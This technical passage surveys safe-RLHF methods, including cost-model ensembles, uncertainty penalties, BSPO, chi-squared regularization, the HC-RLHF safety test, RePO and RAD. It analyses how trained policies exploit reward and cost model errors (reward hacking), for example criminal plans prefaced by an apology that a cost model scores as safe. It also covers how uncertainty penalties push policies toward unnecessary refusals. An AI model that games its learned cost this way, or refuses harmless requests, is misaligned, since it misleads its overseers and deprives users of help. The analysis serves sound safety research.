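| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
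| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Averaging corrects part of the error in both λ and the scores. The learned cost is 0 in every row, so it wouldn't show the improvement.

The choice of rule matters more when only some members miss a particular kind of harm. In the earlier example, an apology lowered the learned cost of a criminal plan from 2 to −1. Suppose two of three cost models make this mistake and the third correctly scores the plan with an apology at 2, while all three score the other responses correctly. With τ = 0 and κ = 0.5, the closed-form policy gives:

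| Cost used | Learned cost of plan with apology | Its share, β = 1 | True cost, β = 1 | Its share, β = 0.1 | True cost, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One misled model | −1 | 29.9% | 0.90 | 66.7% | 2.00 |
| Mean | 0 | 19.1% | 0.38 | over 99.9% | 2.00 |
| Variance penalty | 1 | 10.0% | 0.10 | 66.6% | 0.67 |
| Worst case | 2 | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |

Under weak optimization, taking the mean removes more than half of the excess harm. Under strong optimization it removes none, because a plan with an apology has a mean learned cost of exactly 0, so the policy can write such a plan almost every time and still meet the limit. Taking the worst case removes all of the excess harm, but only because one model scored the harm correctly. If all three had scored it too low, every rule would give the result in the first row.

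Taking the highest cost also makes harmless responses look more harmful. If five cost models have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 on every response, the highest cost is on average 1.16 points too high under the reference policy, which has the same effect as lowering the limit by 1.16. In the results for Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, a much smaller change to an already strict limit raised λ about tenfold. Using the highest cost could therefore push the policy toward refusing harmless requests, or leave it with no way to meet the constraint.

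Developers could compensate by measuring how far the ensemble's highest cost estimate exceeds the mean on the reference policy's responses, then subtracting the average gap. A response's cost would then exceed the mean only when the models disagreed more than usual. The experiment with two gold models could test this correction by replacing the single learned cost model with an ensemble and comparing the gold cost and the rate of unnecessary refusals under each rule for combining the estimates.

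## Uncertainty penalties and limits on how far the policy moves

The spread of scores across an ensemble measures uncertainty. Developers can also estimate uncertainty from a single model, or skip the estimate and keep the policy near responses that the reward and cost models can score reliably.

### The penalized combined score

Let u_r and u_c be the uncertainty, in points, of a response's learned reward and learned cost, and let k_r and k_c set how heavily each counts. The penalized combined score is

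r̂ − k_r·u_r − λ(ĉ + k_c·u_c)

Each unit of reward uncertainty lowers this score by k_r, and each unit of cost uncertainty lowers it by λk_c. If k_r = k_c, cost uncertainty has no effect when λ = 0, and when λ = 5 it lowers the score five times as much as the same amount of reward uncertainty.

If training also updates λ with the penalized cost, the constraint becomes

E[ĉ] ≤ τ − k_c·E[u_c]

The cost penalty therefore acts as a tighter limit, like the proven error margin that Latham and Moharrami subtract. But this margin depends on the policy, which can loosen the limit by writing responses whose costs are less uncertain. The reward penalty doesn't change the limit. It affects λ only by changing which responses the policy writes.

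Suppose λ = 1 and the policy chooses between a useful but unusual answer and a stock refusal:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Uncertainty of each | Score, no penalties | Score, k_r = k_c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual answer | 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Stock refusal | 0.5 | −2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

If the reference policy writes each response half the time and β = 1, the penalties cut the answer's probability from 73% to 31%. With β = 0.1, they cut it from nearly 100% to 0.03%. The penalties also make the choice more sensitive to λ, and they lower the value of λ at which the answer stops scoring higher from 1.67 to 0.67.

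### When the refusal is the right choice

The answer's learned cost is on the safe side of zero, and the answer scores below the refusal only because the models' estimates for it are uncertain. Refusals resemble one another and are common in safety data, so the estimates for them are rarely uncertain. A penalty on uncertainty therefore partly rewards refusing, most strongly on topics the training data rarely cover.

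Training favors responses whose scores are overestimated, and the overestimates tend to be larger where the reward and cost models are less certain. If the errors averaged to zero instead, a developer who cared only about average reward and cost would ignore the uncertainty and prefer the answer with the higher estimated reward minus cost. A response may also be more harmful than its cost score implies, because noisy labels compress large differences in harm.

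If u_c is the standard deviation of a Gaussian error, there is a 31% chance that the answer's true cost is above zero. That is a good reason to refuse if the user asked about combining two obscure drugs. If the user asked for slang in a little-known dialect, the worst outcome is probably a rude phrase, and refusing gives up 2.5 points of helpfulness to avoid it. Using a single k_c for all prompts treats these cases the same. More labels on unusual answers would help in both cases.

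*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the size of the penalty instead of leaving it to developers. It replaces the learned reward with −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where the average runs over the plausible values of the true reward. If those values have a Gaussian distribution with mean r̂ and standard deviation u_r, this equals

r̂ − u_r²/(2β)

The penalty then grows automatically as optimization gets stronger. The formula gives the ensemble mean when β is very large and the worst case when β is close to zero.

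The derivation covers only one reward. If the errors in r and c are uncorrelated, the same formula would subtract (u_r² + λ²u_c²)/(2β) from r − λc. With β = 1, the answer in the example would score 2.50 and the refusal 2.49. With β = 0.1, the answer would score −6.5 and the refusal 2.4.

### Uncertainty from one model's last layer

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding e(x,y). Its last layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that the embedding generalizes well, because it draws on everything the model learned in pretraining, whereas the weights depend on the preference data alone. They therefore estimate how well those data determine the weights, using

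u_r(x,y) = b·√(e(x,y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x,y))

M is the sum of e·eᵀ over every response in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix to make M invertible. The factor b depends on the data and the desired confidence level.

Suppose there are only two features, and 100 training responses had the first while one had the second. If we ignore the small added term, M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response with the first feature has an uncertainty of b/10, and one with the second has an uncertainty of b. Setting b = 1 gives the values in the example above, 0.1 for the refusal and 1 for the unusual answer.

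Zhang and colleagues prove that, with the chosen probability, the reward model's error is at most u_r plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. The estimate takes little computation because M⁻¹ stays fixed during policy training.

The formula can understate uncertainty in two ways. M contains embeddings but no labels, so a common kind of response gets low uncertainty even if annotators consistently misjudged it. M also counts each response separately, although annotators only compared them in pairs. If both responses in every pair shared a feature, the formula would assign that feature low uncertainty, even though the comparisons would contain no information about its weight.

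The test of the estimate used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on assistant replies and on summaries. During PPO, the estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly the same total size, tracked the gap less well. On summaries, its disagreement didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five models didn't fix this.

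### Training against the worst plausible reward

Subtracting u_r from each response's reward assumes the worst about every response separately. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the single set of last-layer weights, among those consistent with the data, that makes the whole policy look worst. They measure the policy against a set of acceptable responses, such as ones that annotators liked. The worst case has an exact formula, so the policy trains on

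E_π[r̂] − E_acceptable[r̂] − b·√(gᵀ M⁻¹ g) − β E[D_KL]

where g is the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the acceptable responses.

This is less pessimistic because one set of weights can't be the worst for every response at once. Suppose a policy writes 100 equally likely responses, each with a different unfamiliar feature and an uncertainty of 1. Separate penalties average 1 point, while the penalty on the average embedding is 0.1 if we leave out the acceptable responses. If all 100 responses had the same unfamiliar feature, both penalties would be 1. The method therefore penalizes a policy that relies on one trick everywhere, but mostly doesn't penalize varied, unusual answers, which should reduce unnecessary refusals. It would also fail to penalize a harmful answer that appears on only a few prompts.

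The researchers then trained on human preferences. They found that GPT-4's judgments depended on the order of the responses, so they combined them with human labels. The table gives the new method's wins and losses, with ties making up the rest:

| Opponent | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with the acceptable responses | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
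| Same uncertainty, separate penalties | 36.0% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| Three-model ensemble, separate penalties | 43.0% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| New method without the acceptable responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

On summaries, the margin over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used the acceptable responses. Much of the 57-point gain probably came from having good summaries to compare with, and the rest from pessimism. On the assistant task, the acceptable responses varied in quality and the margins were smaller.

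*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar penalty based on the reference policy's responses instead of the preference data. The penalty measures how far a response's features are from the average for those responses, relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction.

### Staying within the training data

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, including moves toward responses that the reward model scores accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* presents BSPO, a method that limits the policy according to the reward model's training data.

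The reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the training responses. BSPO counts a token as supported if this output gives it a probability above 0.0001. PPO uses a value model, which estimates after each token how much reward the finished response will earn. BSPO changes what the value model learns:

- after a supported token, the usual estimate
- after an unsupported token, a fixed value below any reward the response could earn, −15 in the main experiments

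The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, while the scores of fully supported responses don't change. The idealized method provably converges to the best policy, according to the learned reward, that uses only supported tokens. The proof therefore doesn't rule out errors among supported responses, and there can be many of these. A 200-token response in which every token had a probability of 0.001 would count as supported, although its total probability would be 10^(−600).

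In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled the data for three reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy had 7 billion. The gold reward kept rising under BSPO with all three reward models. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including four-model ensembles with a worst-case rule or a variance penalty. BSPO moved the policy further from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence, than a KL penalty could without the gold reward declining.

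The researchers ran another test without a gold model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and used GPT-4o to compare the policies' responses. The starting policy had an Elo rating of 1178:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

GPT-4o preferred the final BSPO policy to the starting policy 61.5% of the time and to the final ensemble policy 56.8% of the time. The researchers caution that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model, and that an unfamiliar prompt might have no supported response.

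### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, over the reference policy's responses. It doesn't try to identify where the reward model is reliable. Given this correlation, it defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the learned reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

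The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, minus 1. Let G be the rise in true reward and Ĝ the rise in learned reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the reference policy. They prove that

G ≥ (1/ρ)·[Ĝ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the learned reward rises by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least (2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If the policy moved further to get the same gain, so that χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5 and no longer rules out reward hacking. The bound leads to this objective:

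maximize E[r̂] − σ_r̂·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ²

where σ_r̂ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the reference policy. A less accurate reward model requires a larger penalty.

The chi-squared penalty punishes a policy much more than KL does for making rare responses likely. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 50%, the KL divergence is 6.2, but √χ² is 500. The Rényi penalty that prevented a decline in the heavy-tailed experiments works similarly.

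Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in RLHF with a small learned reward model and a larger gold model. These are medians over five runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented a loss of about 7 points. The choice between them mattered far less, as their results differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). The chi-squared runs were more consistent (0.07). The researchers selected the coefficients using the true reward, which developers wouldn't have. They also found that a policy could hack the larger reward model with enough optimization, so its scores are an imperfect measure of quality.

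### The max-min version

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst reward function that has correlation ρ with the learned one. With the learned reward rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the objective is

maximize ρ·E[r̂] − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − E[r̂]²)

The subtraction inside the square root removes the part of the policy's movement that the gain in learned reward already explains. In the example with ρ = 0.8, a gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the square root is zero, and the guaranteed gain is 1.6 instead of 1. At χ² = 16, the two bounds are almost equal, at −0.48 and −0.5.

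Their RLHF experiment used a 70-million-parameter reward model for training and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. They compared the method with the chi-squared penalty and with the mean of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed:

| Policy | True reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 15.97 | 0 |
| Five-model mean | 16.12 | below max-min |
| Max-min | 16.32 | −0.10 |
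| Chi-squared penalty | 16.51 | −1.84 |

The worst-case column is in standard deviations relative to the reference policy. The max-min policy earned 0.19 points less true reward than the chi-squared policy but did much better in the worst case, as expected, since it trains on the worst case. The ensemble had the smallest gain of the three, but its members were tiny and shared one pretrained model. Ensembles that share a pretrained model were the weaker kind in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

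Developers also have to choose ρ. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do this. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. For RLHF, that value was 0.4.

### Adding a learned cost

None of these experiments trained a policy on a learned cost. The BSPO paper mentions Safe RLHF as an example of training with several reward models and leaves that case to future work. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* states the constrained problem with a KL term as the only limit on how far the policy moves. Dai and colleagues implement this term by splitting it between the reward and the cost, whereas Pandit and colleagues apply it only to the reward, so λ doesn't change its size relative to the reward.

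BSPO is probably the easiest of these methods to extend. Safe RLHF trains its reward and cost models on the same pairs, so one estimate of which tokens are supported could serve both. After an unsupported token, the value models would predict the lowest possible reward and the highest possible cost.

For the correlation methods, ρ would have to describe the combined score, and it would change with λ and with how much the objectives conflict. In the earlier Gaussian example with λ = 2, ρ would be 0.89 if reward and cost were uncorrelated, and 0.77 if helpful responses tended to be harmful. The factor √(1 − ρ²) rises from 0.45 to 0.64, so the same two scoring models would need a stronger penalty on prompts where the objectives conflict.

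A guarantee for the combined score also wouldn't ensure that the policy meets the cost constraint. Even when the max-min bound is applied to cost alone, the true cost can rise while the learned cost falls. Suppose the learned and true costs have a correlation of 0.8, χ² is 4, and training lowers the learned cost by 1 standard deviation. In the worst case, the true cost changes by −0.8 + 0.6 × √(4 − 1), a rise of about 0.24 standard deviations.

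### When the models are wrong about familiar responses

All these methods assume that the scoring models are more reliable on responses similar to their training data. The BSPO paper tested this by pairing the policy's responses from three PPO runs with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. When the responses contained only supported tokens, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of pairs, about as often as on ordinary test data. With unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58–62%. Unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign, but the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the familiar pairs. The gold model may itself be unreliable on unfamiliar text, which would also lower agreement.

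A penalty on uncertainty can make familiar errors more harmful. Return to the unusual answer and the refusal, and add a harmful response in ordinary wording. Its reward is 2 and its true cost is 2, but the cost model confidently gives it −1, and both scores have an uncertainty of 0.1. With λ = 1:

| Response | True score | Learned score | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual answer | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
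| Stock refusal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Harmful response in ordinary wording | 0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Without uncertainty penalties, the policy favors the best response despite the cost model's mistake. Adding them lowers that response's score below that of the worst response, which the policy then favors.

Limits on how far the policy moves have the same weakness. A criminal plan that opens with an apology consists of ordinary words, so BSPO would probably treat all of it as supported. If the reference policy already produced such plans 10% of the time, raising that share to 50% would give a √χ² of only 1.3, compared with 500 for the one-in-a-million response.

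Some familiar errors do show up in the policy's overall behavior, such as the overuse of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. Each list was familiar, so separate penalties would barely increase, but the policy's average embedding would shift, which Zhang and colleagues' method penalizes.

The correlation methods account for familiar errors differently. Errors on the reference policy's responses lower ρ, which strengthens the penalty on all movement away from that policy. However, measuring ρ requires true scores for those responses. If developers used labels from the annotators whose mistakes the model learned, those mistakes would count as agreement and ρ would be too high.

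## Safety tests and tail constraints, and the uncertainty they cover

Developers can test the finished policy before releasing it instead of penalizing uncertain scores during training. They can also constrain the policy's most harmful responses, not only its average harm. Whether either method helps depends on the source of the danger.

Suppose developers score a sample of a policy's responses with the cost model. The difference between the average score and the policy's true average cost has two parts:

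(sample average of ĉ) − E[c] = [(sample average of ĉ) − E[ĉ]] + [E[ĉ] − E[c]]

The first bracket is sampling error, which arises because the developers scored only some of the responses the policy could write. It typically halves when they score four times as many. The second bracket is model error, which stays the same however many responses the cost model scores. The spread of cost across responses is a separate problem, because even with a perfect cost model and an unlimited sample, a policy with a low average cost can write some very harmful responses.

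| Method | Sampling error | Spread of cost | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the average learned cost | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty on every response with a positive learned cost | No | Yes | No |
| Constraint on the highest learned costs | No | Yes | No |
| Human labels on a random sample of responses | Yes | Counts harmful responses but ignores severity | Yes, apart from labeling mistakes |

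Latham and Moharrami's certificate also covers model error, but only under its own assumptions.

### A safety test on held-out prompts

HC-RLHF, the method that Chittepu and colleagues developed, deals with sampling error. Developers divide their prompts into two sets, train the policy on one and test it on the other. The algorithm returns the policy only if

(sample average of ĉ) + t·s/√m ≤ τ

where m is the number of test responses and s is the standard deviation of their scores. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the failure probability that developers will accept. For δ = 0.1 and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and developers can go back to the base model.

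Suppose the limit is 0, the average score is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 5. With 4,000 test responses, the upper bound on the true average is −0.2 and the policy passes. With 400, the bound is +0.02 and the same policy fails, because the sample is too small to rule out a true average above the limit.

The t-test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range for the scores. With a 40-point range and 4,000 responses, the margin would be 0.68 points instead of 0.10.

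A policy often looks better on the prompts it trained on than on new ones. To make it likelier to pass the test, HC-RLHF trains it under a pessimistic constraint:

(average of ĉ) + K·s ≤ τ, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m

B is the batch size, and each t matches its own sample size. With 128 responses per batch and 4,000 test responses, K is about 0.5. If s is 5, the average learned cost has to be 2.5 points below the limit during training, about 25 times the margin in the final test.

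This constraint also slightly discourages spread in the learned cost. For a response whose learned cost is z standard deviations above average, one more point of cost lowers its training score by λ(1 + Kz). With K = 0.5, that reduction is 2λ at z = 2 and zero at z = −2. The policy therefore gains nothing by lowering a learned cost that is already very low, which weakens the incentive to find responses whose harm the cost model greatly underestimates.

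### What the guarantee covers

Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. A policy whose average cost is above the limit can pass the test only if the upper bound computed for that average is below the average itself. A valid upper bound is too low in this way with probability at most δ.

The proof requires each test score to equal, on average, the quantity that the test bounds. This holds because the paper defines safety as E[ĉ] ≤ τ, using the learned cost ĉ rather than the true cost c. If the definition used E[c], model error would bias the scores and the proof would fail.

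In the earlier Gaussian example with a noisy cost model, a policy with a learned cost of −0.1 has a true cost of 0.95. Scoring more test responses would only make this policy more likely to pass, and with enough of them it would pass almost every time.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts could become more common after release, or that users could rephrase them to avoid detection.

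The failure probability δ is the maximum chance that a single test passes a policy above the limit, not the maximum share of harmful responses. If developers set δ = 0.1 and tested ten policies that were all barely above the limit, each on fresh prompts, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one passed. Dividing δ by the number of planned tests corrects for this.

### Results for HC-RLHF

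Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using δ = 0.1, τ = 0 and 1,000 training examples drawn for each trial. No trial returned an unsafe policy, as judged by the learned cost on a large held-out dataset. A procedure with a true failure rate of 9.5% would still produce no unsafe policies in 30 trials 5% of the time, so the result barely supports a rate below 10%. Every policy also passed the safety test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe one.

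They then compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. They ran each comparison only once. Safe RLHF aims for an average cost right at the limit, so its policies can easily end up slightly above it. Giving Safe RLHF a somewhat lower limit might have worked too.

The paper also reports win rates from GPT-4, although its appendix identifies the judge as the smaller GPT-4o-mini. For the Llama model, HC-RLHF did as follows against Safe RLHF:

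| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, safety-related prompts | 27.7% | 55.4% | 16.9% |
| Helpfulness, 100 test prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 test prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results. The judge was independent of the cost model, so its judgments are better evidence than the paper's plots of learned scores. The lead in harmlessness is about two standard errors, so it could be much smaller than measured. Any improvement came from how HC-RLHF trained the policy, because the safety test only accepts or rejects a finished policy.

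### How an average hides harm

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, and the cost model correctly assigns a cost of −1 to 90 of them and +8 to the other 10. The average cost is (−90 + 80)/100 = −0.1, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful.

The standard deviation is 2.7. With 100 test responses, HC-RLHF's upper bound would be about +0.25 and the policy would fail. With 4,000 responses in the same proportions, the bound would be about −0.05 and the policy would pass. The larger sample reduces the sampling error enough for the test to correctly confirm that the average is below zero.

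Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation", because the negative costs of safe responses compensate for the positive costs of harmful ones. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

maximize E[r̂ − λ·max(ĉ, 0)] − β E[D_KL]

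In the example, the average of max(ĉ, 0) is 80/100 = 0.8. This average reaches zero only when no response has a positive learned cost, but Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty depends on max(E[ĉ] − τ, 0), which is already zero for this policy. They constrained the average because they expected that limiting every response would make training brittle, with the policy optimizing against its single worst violation. RePO avoids this by averaging the violations.

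In each batch, RePO trains responses with learned cost ĉ ≤ 0 on the learned reward r̂ alone and the others on (r̂ − λĉ)/(1 + λ). It raises the multiplier λ in proportion to the average violation, up to a fixed maximum, and never lowers it. The usual theory of multipliers relies on some policy being strictly below the limit, which is impossible here because the limit is zero and the violation, max(ĉ, 0), is never negative.

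Peng and colleagues trained two models with the cost model that the Safe RLHF team released. They used the same cost model to judge responses to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4 to judge responses to a mostly different set:

| Starting model | Training | Average learned cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
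| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction data only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safety compensation occurred in the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca, whose average learned cost was far below zero even though 9.4% of its responses had a positive learned cost. RePO reduced this share to 3.9% and had a higher learned reward. GPT-4 evaluations also rated RePO as safer, but still classified 28% of its responses as unsafe.

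GPT-4 rated even the untrained Alpaca 20 percentage points lower than the cost model did, so the prompts account for some of the disagreement between the two judges. For the Safe RLHF policy, the gap was 39 points. It could have widened because the policy exploited the cost model or because the prompts differed.

### Rectification with a misled cost model

RePO removes the responses that the cost model classifies as harmful. In the serial-killer example, 5% of the reference policy's responses were plans that opened with an apology. If the cost model is accurate and λ is very large, the plans disappear, with or without the apology, and the policy always refuses, whereas a limit of 0 on the average cost let it write a plan half the time.

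If the apology misleads the cost model as before, the policy still stops writing the plain plan, but the plan with an apology counts as safe and keeps its full reward of 4, while the refusal earns 1. With β = 1, the policy writes the plan with an apology 67% of the time. The cost model scores every response as safe, but the true average cost is 0.67. Under the average constraint, 72% of responses were plans, with or without an apology, so rectification removes very little of the harm here, though it removes nearly all of it when the cost model is right.

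### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method that aims for first-order stochastic dominance. Here that means every percentile of the trained policy's cost, including the median and the 90th, is no higher than the same percentile of the reference policy's cost.

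Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of a policy's responses don't exceed. RAD requires

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement and w(q) sets how much each percentile counts. The uniform version weights all percentiles equally. Another version counts only the top 10% of costs, whose average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the policy with 90 responses at −1 and 10 at +8, the CVaR is 8. To train on this requirement, RAD estimates the percentiles from sampled responses and smooths the formula so that it has usable gradients.

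A policy can satisfy the uniform version while its worst responses become more harmful, because the formula ignores percentiles where the trained policy does worse than the reference policy. Suppose every response from the reference policy has a cost of 0, while 90% of the trained policy's responses have a cost of −12 and 10% have a cost of +50. The left side is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets the κ of 10 that the researchers used. Their guarantee of lower risk therefore requires that no such reversals remain. They say reversals typically approach zero as training converges.

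They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven weightings, using three random seeds. For comparison, they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10. The same cost model judged safety on the main test prompts, while GPT-4o-mini compared responses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training:

| Method | Safe (cost model) | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
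|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |

The exponential, power, Wang and linear versions count all percentiles but give more weight to higher costs. Before this training, the cost model rated 55% of the model's responses safe.

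The CVaR version had the highest share of safe responses. Its average learned cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, as one might expect from a method that ignores the other 90% of responses, and it won fewer comparisons on learned reward. Its lead on HarmBench was only 3.7 percentage points, less than the variation between seeds. The power and exponential versions had clearer leads of 9.7 and 8.1 points, while the uniform and Wang versions were slightly behind Safe RLHF.

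The 97% figure is circular in the usual way, because the policy was trained against the same cost model that judged it. The figure also depends on the cost model's zero point, which the paper's standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine. RAD's constraint is less sensitive to the zero point because it compares the policy's costs with the reference policy's, so a constant added to all costs cancels out.

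### Why the tail magnifies cost-model errors

In a sample of 100 responses, an error of 5 points on one response changes the average cost by 0.05. If that response has one of the 10 highest costs, the same error changes the CVaR, which is the average of those 10 costs, by 0.5. An average absolute error of 0.5 points across the sample can change the average cost by at most 0.5, but the CVaR by up to 5.

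The learned tail also tends to contain overestimates. Suppose every response has a true cost of −1 and the cost model adds Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top 10% of learned costs then average about 0.75, so the policy seems to have a harmful tail when it has none. Training against that tail would teach the policy to avoid harmless responses, such as advice to call a locksmith, that the cost model wrongly scores as harmful.

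Harm that the cost model misses has the opposite effect, because it never enters the learned tail. Suppose the cost model scores 5 of the 10 harmful responses in the earlier example at −1 instead of +8. The learned average falls from −0.1 to −0.55, an error of 0.45. The learned CVaR falls from 8 to 3.5, an error of 4.5. The five missed responses get the same score as the harmless ones, so the CVaR constraint does not train the policy to stop producing them.

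Noisy labels also compress the largest costs, which a tail constraint depends on. A batch of 128 responses has only about 13 in its top tenth, so each estimate of the tail has considerable sampling error.

Developers still have reason to consider the tail, because severe harms matter more than an average suggests. But a tail constraint requires a cost model that is accurate on the responses in the tail, and overall ranking accuracy doesn't measure that.

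### Testing with fresh human labels

To cover model error, developers can have people label a random sample of the finished policy's responses. Suppose annotators check 300 and find none harmful. If the true harmful rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. This probability is 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the harmful rate is about 1%.

The ordinary formula for a margin of error doesn't work here, because it would give a margin of zero when all 300 labels are identical. One harmful response among the 300 would raise the exact bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 labeled responses, none of them harmful.

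Developers could keep HC-RLHF's design but use these labels instead of learned costs in the safety test. The same proof would bound the chance of returning a policy that people judge too harmful. Training could still use the cost model, and a policy that had exploited the model's errors would fail the test. If 67% of the policy's responses were criminal plans with an apology, a few dozen labels would be enough to detect the problem.

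The labeled responses have to come from the finished policy, because labels on an earlier policy's responses would miss errors that training exploited later. Developers who use the labels to retrain the policy or choose between versions need new labels for the final test.

Safe/unsafe labels don't show severity, so developers may want separate limits for the most severe harms. Labels can also be wrong. If annotators notice only 80% of harmful responses, a 1% bound on the rate they would flag allows a true rate of up to 1.25%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, point out that any bias in the human labels also biases the certificate, and that people often disagree about safety.

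### Combining a few labels with many model scores

Human labels are expensive, while a model can classify thousands of responses cheaply. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels to correct the model's average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for yes/no judgments:

corrected rate = (model's rate on the large sample) + (human rate − model's rate on the labeled sample)

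Suppose a model flags 2% of 10,000 responses as harmful. On a separate random sample of 400 responses, people flag 20 and the model flags 8, a difference of 3 percentage points. The corrected rate is 2% + 3% = 5%.

The variance of this estimate is the variance of the model's judgments divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the difference between human and model judgments divided by 400. If people agreed with all 8 of the model's flags and found 12 more, the variance is

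(0.02 × 0.98)/10,000 + (0.03 − 0.03²)/400 ≈ 0.000075

Its square root is 0.86 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points and the harmful rate is probably between 3.3% and 6.7%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 labels, so scoring a million responses with the model would hardly reduce it.

| Method | Estimated harmful rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
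| 10,000 model judgments alone | 2% | ±0.3 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 5% | ±2.1 points |
| PPI | 5% | ±1.7 points |
| Correction from the model's error rates | 5% | ±2.8 points |

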